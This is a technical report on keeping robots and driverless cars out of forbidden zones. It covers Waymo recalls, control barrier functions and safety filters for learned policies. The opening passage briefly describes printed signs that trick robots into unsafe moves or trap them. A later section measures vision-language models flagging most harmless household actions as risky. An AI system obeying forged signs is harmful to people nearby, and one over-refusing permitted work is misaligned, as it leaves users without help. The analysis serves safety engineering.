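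A designer could therefore let unverified signs add restrictions but never lift them. Sprute and colleagues' map software follows a similar rule, since a newly taught border can close a free cell but can't reopen a closed one. The rule would have blocked the signs in *CHAI* that labeled a roof safe or directed a car to proceed. But it would also leave a robot stuck when a road worker's sign legitimately directs traffic through a closed lane, unless a person or a digitally signed message confirmed the exception.

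A robot following this rule would still obey false restrictions, so an attacker could trap it with a few printed signs. The robot could ask a human operator whenever an unverified sign leaves it no way forward. That takes up the operator's time, and Steinberg and Gal warn that people who receive too many false alerts learn to ignore them.

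## What do the incidents show?

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes and construction zones at least 24 times. These are the best-documented zone entries so far, and none required anyone to deceive a robot. Some cars failed to recognise a closure sign, while others may have recognised the closure but prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo eventually kept its driverless cars off freeways, which works whether or not they recognise a closure.

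Most of the details come from recall reports, which manufacturers must file with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when they find a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software. It also writes the reports, so the causes listed are its own findings. The number of cars in a recall is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. The affected cars share software, so Waymo reports the defect in 100% of them, even if only a few ever malfunctioned.

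### Chains, gates and floodwater

Waymo's cars have hit physical barriers as well as crossed boundaries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had cited seven of them in its investigation, and Waymo reported the other nine. The stated cause is either how the cars detected the barriers or how they responded to them, but the report does not give the number of collisions for each.

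Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation opened in May 2024, and it finished updating its 1,212 cars that December. The new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, according to the report, which gives no collision rates from before or after the update. The last collision happened on 11 December, partway through the update, so the car may still have had the old software.

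On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to get through, and drove on at reduced speed. A better sensor would not necessarily have helped, because the car had already detected the hazard and failed to respond correctly.

Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle. A car that stopped for every sheet of water would be useless in heavy rain, and stopping on a fast road risks a collision with the traffic behind. But a car can't always tell from the surface how deep the water is, so a policy of slowing down will sometimes take it into water it should have avoided. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after this one event.

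### When a car stops for a school bus and then drives on

An American school bus creates a temporary forbidden zone while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, and other drivers generally have to wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its arm.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on to clear the road, because the rule against blocking the bus took priority over the rule to wait, which was still in place.

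The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting.

This is the clearest account in any of the recalls of how a car can recognise a boundary and still cross it. It also shows why developers have to repeat boundary tests after every update, since the release that caused the fault changed a different part of the software. This cause may not be the only one. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and that most violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

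### Thirteen freeway entries in spring 2026

One Waymo car drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. The report also describes the construction zones as planned in advance, so a map with up-to-date closures could have kept the cars off those ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its "awareness and response" to closures. This suggests that the closures were also missing from the information used to plan the routes.

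On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. The report attributes these entries to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" near a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account fits the first explanation, since a car might swerve to avoid merging traffic, but a passenger can't know how the software weighed its options.

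Waymo has not published how its software ranks hazards, but made-up numbers can illustrate why a car might cross a line of cones. Suppose the software gives each possible path a penalty, with 10 points for a likely collision with a merging truck and 6 for crossing the cones. The car crosses the cones. If the developer raises the penalty for crossing to 12, the car stays in its lane and risks hitting the truck, which could be the worse choice if the closed lane is empty. A third path is usually better, such as braking early enough to let the truck in.

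Waymo rolled out the software remedy from 16 to 29 June. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. The update also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be in a construction zone, which shortens its stopping distance when the boundary has failed. Waymo changed its operations too, to improve how it identifies planned closures and to make remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

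### Eleven more in the autumn

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events after the remedy, between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, on 9 November, three cars entered freeway lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

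None of the eleven events falls in the three months after the June remedy. The update may have worked at first, the cars may have encountered fewer closures in summer, or Waymo may not have started counting until 1 October.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department's reasons were the three cars' entry into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and a separate encounter with the police. Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return. In the meantime, it plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

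By 18 November Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026). The next day it filed the closed-lane recall, number 26E086.

Press reports differ on how many cars that recall covers. Rivers gives 4,488, covering both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, and Wilkins gives "over 4,400". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, the same number as in the June recall. Somebody probably copied the old figure, so 4,488 is more credible.

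### Police cars, hand signals and tape

Construction crews use standard cones and signs, but police often improvise. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. Rivers adds that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder, but dates the event to the day after the three entries of 9 November.

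In a traffic break, drivers have to work out from the position and behaviour of the police cars that nobody may pass, because there is no sign or cone. Software that classed the police cars as ordinary slow vehicles would look for a way around them, which is normally the right thing to do. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo, so no digital message, such as one of California's emergency geofence orders, was involved. An officer had to physically block the gap to enforce the boundary.

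A second recall on 19 November concerned people who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished the update for this fault on 6 November. These accounts suggest that the car followed the officer's directions only while the officer was visible. In Wang and colleagues' road-sign tests, however, three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it was gone. A car needs some memory to obey an officer who steps behind a van, but it also needs a way to tell when the order has ended.

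On 20 November, two days after news of the freeway suspension, a Waymo car crossed police tape into a blocked intersection in Phoenix. *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) reports that support staff guided the car out remotely. *Waymo drives through police scene* (FOX 10 Phoenix, 2026) describes an active crash scene and says that an officer had to call Waymo's support line. The video is good evidence that the car crossed the tape, but it doesn't establish why. The car may have failed to detect the tape, or detected it without treating it as a closure.

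### Which step failed?

A closure can fail to stop a car because it isn't on the map, because the car doesn't recognise the marker, or because something else takes priority over it. The flood and the officer's hand signals don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In the flood, the car recognised the hazard but responded too weakly. In the case of the officer, the car seems to have stopped following the hand signals too soon.

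| Event | Date | Known cases | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | December 2022 to December 2024 | 16 collisions | Detection or response, in unknown shares |
| School buses | September to November 2025 | 12 citations | Waiting was outranked by not blocking the bus |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | 11 and 19 April 2026 | 6 entries | Signs not recognised, and closures probably missing from the map |
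| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 1 entry | Water detected, but the car only slowed |
| Cones in the Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | 7 entries | Closure outranked, not recognised, or both |
| Closed freeway lanes | 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 11 entries | Not established for each event |
| Officer's hand signals | By 6 November 2026 | 1 collision | Signal apparently forgotten once out of view |
| Police traffic break | November 2026 | 1 attempt | Unknown |
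| Police tape in Phoenix | 20 November 2026 | 1 entry | Unknown |

These failures need different fixes. A road agency could prevent some entries by publishing closures promptly, and brighter cones or more training pictures could help with recognition. These measures would have made little difference with the school buses or the flood, because the cars had already detected what they needed to.

We can learn much less from the incidents about whether trained or hand-written rules are better at keeping a car out of a forbidden zone, because the recall reports treat the whole driving system as one component. When they describe a car as "inappropriately prioritizing" something, the cause could be a number an engineer set or a tendency the system learned in training. The school-bus fault may have involved both, because a new prediction method triggered a feature that Waymo had added on purpose.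 The incidents are therefore good evidence that a complete, heavily tested system can miss or override markers, but not that a learned policy was at fault.

### How often does it happen?

None of the recall reports includes the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which is needed to calculate an entry rate. Eleven entries between 1 October and 9 November would be a rate of 1.1% if Waymo's cars met 1,000 freeway closures in that period, or 0.011% if they met 100,000. A rate of 1.1% would be alarming, while the lower rate might compare well with that of human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes.

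The entries were also not independent. At least 16 of the 24 known freeway entries happened on four days. Such clustering is expected when cars run the same software, because if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. The 24 entries may therefore represent only a handful of different mistakes, but each mistake can send several cars into the same work site.

Shared software also has an advantage, because the company can close that stretch of road on every car's map after the first entry. This might have prevented some of the seven entries on 18 May, depending on how far apart they were in time and place.

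The clustering makes it harder to show that a remedy works. The 3,000 clean approaches that would support an entry rate below one in 1,000 can't all be trips past the same row of cones, because those would test only one arrangement. California could ask for results from many separate work sites, including some with badly laid cones, temporary signs or lanes that merge just before the closure.

Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The closed-lane events do not contradict this. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn events, and cars with an excellent overall crash record can still handle one rare situation badly.

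Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a given distance, two of them in closed lanes. A robotaxi fleet that was twice as dangerous in closed lanes would have four crashes there over the same distance. If it had only one crash everywhere else, its total would be five, or 95% fewer than the human drivers. A passenger choosing how to cross the city should care most about the total, but a road worker behind the cones has more reason to care about the four crashes in closed lanes.

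The lack of injuries is only somewhat reassuring. Even if the eleven entries were independent, eleven without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. The DMV based its ban on the presence of workers, vehicles and equipment in the zones. With so few entries, that was a reasonable basis for concluding that repeated entries were dangerous without waiting for a collision.

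### Keeping the cars away from the problem

After the flood and the spring freeway entries, Waymo first limited where or when its cars could drive, and these limits took effect much faster than the software fixes. In the autumn it updated the software first and limited freeway driving only after three more cars had entered closed lanes.

| Problem | Limit on driving | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|
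| Flood on 20 April 2026 | The same day | Still in development on 6 May |
| Bay Area entries on 18 May 2026 | After a meeting on 19 May | 16 to 29 June |
| Entries from 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 11 November in California, by 18 November elsewhere | An update on 6 November, with the final remedy still in development later that month |

After the flood, Waymo changed its maps and added weather-related controls to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. After the Bay Area entries, it restricted freeway driving, which NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes as the interim measure while the company developed a remedy. The November suspension was at least the third time that year that Waymo had restricted freeway driving because of closures.

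In effect, these limits are geofences, so a car that can't reliably recognise a row of cones can still follow a route that avoids the freeway. The company can also impose them without finding out which part of the software caused the problem. This probably explains much of the difference in speed between the limits and the software update, which Waymo began four weeks after the May entries.

But the limits are very broad. To keep its cars out of a few closed lanes, Waymo had to give up every freeway, including the many that had no construction. Similarly, the margin around the garden made the closed area much larger than the small forbidden zone it protected. Waymo could keep its cars off only the roads with planned work, but they might then enter closures that are missing from its data.

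A limit also covers only the kinds of places its designer anticipated. The freeway suspension could not have stopped the car that crossed the police tape in Phoenix, because that happened at an intersection. A flood limit based on weather could miss a burst water main on a dry day. Such limits are a good way to reduce risk while engineers look for the cause, but a car that drives throughout a city will still meet closures that nobody predicted.

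### Delivery robots and mining trucks

A remote operator can also make the wrong decision at a boundary. In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot rolled through a police cordon near a high school in Hollywood, where officers were responding to a false report of a shooting. A bystander had lifted the tape for it. Serve said a remote operator had decided to continue.

The robot's behaviour looked much like the Waymo car's in Phoenix, but the remedy would be different. Better tape detection would not have helped if the operator could see the tape and went ahead anyway. The company would need to train its operators to stay out of emergency scenes, or have the software stop the robot until someone at the scene approves. Remote staff got the Waymo car out of trouble, so the two cases suggest that human help is useful but not a reliable boundary by itself.

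A mine can control its surroundings much more tightly than a city can. Driverless haul trucks usually follow digital routes within a designated area, and the mine restricts which people and vehicles may enter. But in August 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart driven by a person, and the two collided. The truck was following its assigned route and detected the cart, but could not stop in time.

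The truck and the water cart were both allowed in the area where they were driving, so a count of zone entries would record no violation by the truck that day. Keeping a robot inside a boundary protects the people outside it, but the safety of people inside still depends on whether the robot detects them early enough and whether they know where the robot will turn.

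## Does combining a marker with a learned policy work better?

Adding a safety filter to a learned policy makes a robot much safer, but a policy that has never practised being corrected often can't finish its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, put an obstacle in the path of a real robot arm. Without a filter, two normally trained policies hit the obstacle in every run. With the filter, neither policy hit it, but one completed only 5% of its tasks. After more varied training, that policy completed 65% to 90% of its tasks, still without a collision.

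Those tests involved obstacles. There is less research on forbidden zones, and the main studies pair the filter with ordinary driving software instead of a learned policy.

### From a proposed action to a permitted one

In the usual design, a marker or map supplies the boundary, and the learned policy proposes an action many times a second. A filter predicts where each action would take the robot. It passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest action that respects the boundary. Constrained training instead limits the average number of entries into the forbidden zone over many runs, and it doesn't check actions while the robot is working.

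Many filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. Let *d* be the robot's distance to a fence. The rule is

rate of change of *d* ≥ −*κd*

where the designer chooses *κ*. If *κ* is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2 m away, but only at 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m. A robot that always drives at the limit, starting 2 m away, is 0.74 m from the fence after one second, 0.27 m after two and 0.10 m after three. In theory it never arrives.

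If the policy proposes a steady 1 m/s towards the fence, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1 m away, and then slows it down. The filter limits only movement towards the fence. If a robot that can move in any direction is 0.5 m away, and its policy proposes 1 m/s towards the fence and 1 m/s along it, the filter halves the speed towards the fence and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

### What the guarantee assumes

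Mathematically, a robot that starts outside the zone and obeys this rule can't enter, provided it can brake as hard as the rule requires. A robot driving at the limit must slow down at a rate of *κ* times its speed, which is 2 m/s² at 2 m/s. The robot in the earlier stopping table brakes at only 1 m/s², after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The rule allows it to travel at 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the zone, but it needs 2.4 m to stop, so it would end up 0.4 m inside.

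A smaller *κ* fixes this by making the robot slow down earlier, but it restricts speed more than necessary close to the fence. With *κ* at 0.5, the robot can approach at no more than 1 m/s from 2 m away and 0.25 m/s from half a metre. A filter that calculates the stopping distance directly could safely allow 1.8 m/s at 2 m and 0.8 m/s at half a metre.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot knows its position. If the robot is 30 cm closer to the fence than it estimates, the filter can stop it 30 cm inside the zone without detecting a violation. The filter therefore still needs the margin for position error calculated earlier for geofences.

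The filter needs an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands, and a wet floor or a heavy load can make that model wrong. The robot also keeps moving between checks. At 2 m/s with 20 checks a second, it travels 10 cm before the next check.

### A geofence for cars

Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, simulated two cars that had to stay inside a fenced area. They used a neural network to improve the vehicle model rather than to drive the car. The network corrects a standard set of equations for how a car moves, to account for effects such as tyre grip and the shift of weight during braking.

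The filter predicts the car's distance to the fence 0.3 seconds ahead. If the car would lose too much of its current distance in that time, the filter searches for the smallest change in steering and braking that prevents it. If it finds no such change, it brakes fully.

The best setting for one of the cars, an Audi, let it close up to 45% of its remaining distance to the fence every 0.3 seconds, or a *κ* of about 2. At that setting, the car is allowed to approach the fence at 16 m/s from 8 m away. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 16 m to stop, so it also has to steer away.

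The results fit this calculation. Yu and Scheidegger used a score from 0 to 1, which falls when the filter misses a danger, intervenes needlessly or intervenes without keeping the car inside. The Audi scored up to 0.935 with steering and braking, but only about 0.60 with braking alone. A simpler filter, which checked whether full braking would still stop the car in time, scored about 0.80 with the same vehicle models.

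| | Audi | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equations | 0.850 | 0.832 |
| Equations with more accurate steering geometry | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Equations with learned corrections, best version | 0.935 | 0.922 |

Learning therefore helped, but better steering geometry provided more than half of the improvement for the Audi and most of it for the Lincoln. The best versions still intervened in 6.6% of the Audi's safe cases and 5.0% of the Lincoln's. The score doesn't give the number of escapes, but by its definition, a score of 0.935 could mean that up to 12% of dangerous cases ended outside the fence.

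These results are far from a guarantee that the car will never cross the fence. The filter can break the fence constraint at a heavy penalty, because otherwise its calculation might have no solution. The tests also used only fixed fences, and Yu and Scheidegger leave errors in the car's estimated position for future work. They list drifting positions, outdated maps and manipulated satellite signals among the causes of fence violations. A filter that relies on the same position or map can't detect these faults by itself.

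### Zones described in words

A filter can also get its boundary from a sentence. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a filter for wheeled robots that accepts instructions such as "avoid rugs". GPT-4o, a language model, fills in a short form with the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep from it and any speed limit. Vision software finds the object in the camera images and adds it to a map. The filter simulates possible movements and steps in when the proposed movement would leave too little room.

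The researchers tested four exclusion zones (clothes, plant corners, rugs and a swimming pool) with five simulated runs each. The robot stayed out in all 20 runs. It stayed out in 70% of runs with an earlier language-based method and in 25% with a filter that only considered solid obstacles. This is direct evidence about forbidden zones, though 20 runs without an entry are compatible with an entry rate of up to 14%.

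The study doesn't isolate what the filter contributed, because the route planner used the same map and already drew its routes around the zones. The simulation also gave the robot its exact position and noise-free sensors. In a real office, a small robot obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk" despite some drift in its position, but this was only a demonstration.

The form is useful because an owner can read it before the robot moves. GPT-4o filled it in correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and returned a request for clarification in the other eight. These results are encouraging, but the attempts covered only 12 different instructions.

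### When the filter has to find the hazard

A filter with a map of the zone doesn't have to recognise anything in a picture, but filters for obstacles usually do, and their results show how much that matters. *VLSA* describes AEGIS, a filter for robot arms. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, a detector locates it in the picture, and depth cameras measure its shape. The software then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in separate egg-shaped volumes, and a control barrier function keeps the volumes apart.

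In 1,600 simulated episodes with the vision-language-action model π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the hand could move but not rotate, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could also rotate. Task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation and from 57.8% to 67.5% with it, partly because the arm knocked over fewer things that then got in its way.

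AEGIS comes with a proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle, yet more than a fifth of episodes still ended in a collision. The proof holds only if the two volumes fully enclose the hand and the obstacle. Sometimes the model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software discarded too many depth measurements and made the obstacle's volume too small. The filter also did not cover the rest of the arm, which could hit something.

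A forbidden zone with known coordinates avoids most of these errors because the robot doesn't have to name or measure an object. It depends on its position estimate instead. Avoiding those errors is a good reason to give a filter a marked boundary where one exists.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained the filter itself. Their neural network takes camera images and a rule such as "avoid the milk box", and estimates whether a proposed movement will lead to a violation. In a simulated block-moving task, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success also fell from 100% to 40%.

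Poor vision wasn't the main reason for the remaining collisions in that task. Even when the researchers gave the filter the exact position of every object, the arm collided in 46% of runs, though it completed the task in 60%. Exact positions helped much more in a table-wiping task, where they reduced collisions from 72% to 48% of runs.

The filter responded to the wording. In tests that steered the arm towards one object at a time, the arm touched a forbidden object in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from training, the collision rate for forbidden objects doubled to 52%. A trained filter can therefore have the same difficulty with unfamiliar boundaries as a trained policy. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter offers no guarantee.

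### Training a policy to cope with corrections

Huang and colleagues came closest to comparing training, a filter and both. Their robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. They trained π0.5 and another vision-language-action model, GR00T N1.5, on three sets of 200 demonstrations per task. One set contained only ordinary movements, one included 150 demonstrations that took varied paths with no obstacle in the way, and one included 150 that went around an obstacle. The table shows how often the arm finished without a collision, out of 20 runs for each entry.

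| | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary movements, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary movements, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision in these 240 runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 1.2%. But when the policy had ordinary training, the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered, and the policy couldn't continue the task from there. AEGIS had the same problem. It sometimes lifted the arm higher than it usually went in the policy's training data, and on long tasks with rotation, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

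Varied training couldn't replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. Oddly, avoidance training did worse, but with so few runs, this could be chance.

In this experiment, the filter made the robot safe while training kept it useful. A developer could apply the same idea to a forbidden room by training the robot on recorded trips that reach the same destination by several routes. Otherwise, the robot may keep driving back to a doorway after the filter turns it away.

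Avoidance training for one task may also help with another. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones from the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary training alone.

### How much protection do two layers add?

If a robot has both a learned constraint and a filter, it enters a zone only when both miss the boundary. The chance of that is

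chance that the first layer misses × chance that the second misses when the first has

Suppose each layer misses 1% of boundaries. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 1 boundary in 10,000. But if a fifth of the first layer's misses have a cause that also makes the second layer miss, both miss about 1 in 500, which is 20 times as many.

Making the second layer better at detecting other boundaries barely helps while the shared cause still blinds it:

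| | Second layer misses 1% when no shared cause blinds it | Second layer misses 0.1% when no shared cause blinds it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A fifth of the first layer's misses also blind the second | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 500 |

The developer would gain more by removing the shared cause of failure. A shared camera or map is a common example. In AEGIS, the policy and the filter both use pictures of the same scene, so glare or a blocked view can affect both. In Feng and colleagues' system, the planner and the filter use the same map, so a rug missing from the map is missing for both. An error in a shared position estimate can also affect every layer that uses it.

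Layers are less likely to fail at the same time if they rely on different things, such as a vacuum's map and a magnetic strip, or Waymo's map restrictions and its cars' ability to recognise cones.

None of these studies measured how often two layers miss the same boundary. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need 30,000 approaches without a joint miss to support a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. An easier test would collect cases that the first layer misses and run the second layer on those alone. If the second layer also missed 20 out of 100 of these cases, the layers would be far from independent.

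### Frozen robots

A filter that blocks too much can be nearly as useless as one that blocks too little. In Feng and colleagues' exclusion-zone tests, the earlier language-based method drew zones so wide that the robot ran out of time in 45% of runs. Their system reduced this to 5%, but in another 5% of runs its filter kept overriding the planner even though a safe route existed.

General-purpose models are especially likely to be overcautious when judging household hazards. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and a proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. In simulated household tasks, it caught 88% of the dangerous steps, but only 22% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better.

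To reduce these false alarms, the team trained two small models, called EMBGuard, on 15,100 pairs of pictures and actions. Both raised fewer false alarms, but the larger one still judged only 54.3% of the real photographs correctly. A program that flagged every case as risky would have scored about the same, since 179 of the 329 test cases were risky. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the cases.

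Other models make the opposite mistake and miss violations. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could tell when a robot arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught only 56.4% of the violations, and four models caught fewer than 2%. These models are too unreliable to determine on their own where a boundary is or whether a robot has crossed it.

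They can also be slow. The larger EMBGuard model takes about 0.7 seconds per judgement, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 70 cm. Once AEGIS has located the obstacle, its calculation takes less than a thousandth of a second. EMBGuard also judges actions described in words, so it is better suited to checking a plan in advance than to correcting a moving robot. Its explanations can help planning models choose precautions. When the models received the correct hazard and type of risk, they chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong.

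### Enforcing the wrong boundary

A filter enforces whatever boundary it receives. Feng and colleagues warn that an ambiguous instruction, a missed object or a drifting position can make that boundary wrong. The robot may then avoid a harmless area and enter the forbidden one, and a log of the filter's decisions would show nothing unusual.

A control barrier function can even make a robot move when it should stay put. Inside a zone, *d* is negative, so the rule requires *d* to increase. With *κ* at 1, a robot 1 m inside must head for the edge at 1 m/s or more. This helps if the robot has strayed into the zone. But if a vacuum is waiting at its dock and a map error places it 1 m inside a no-go area, the filter overrides the policy's correct command to stay still and drives the vacuum away.

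A designer can prevent this by having the robot stop and ask for help when its estimated position suddenly jumps. A slow drift is harder to catch, because each new position looks plausible. To detect drift, the robot needs to compare its estimated position with something outside the map, such as a strip or printed code at a known place.
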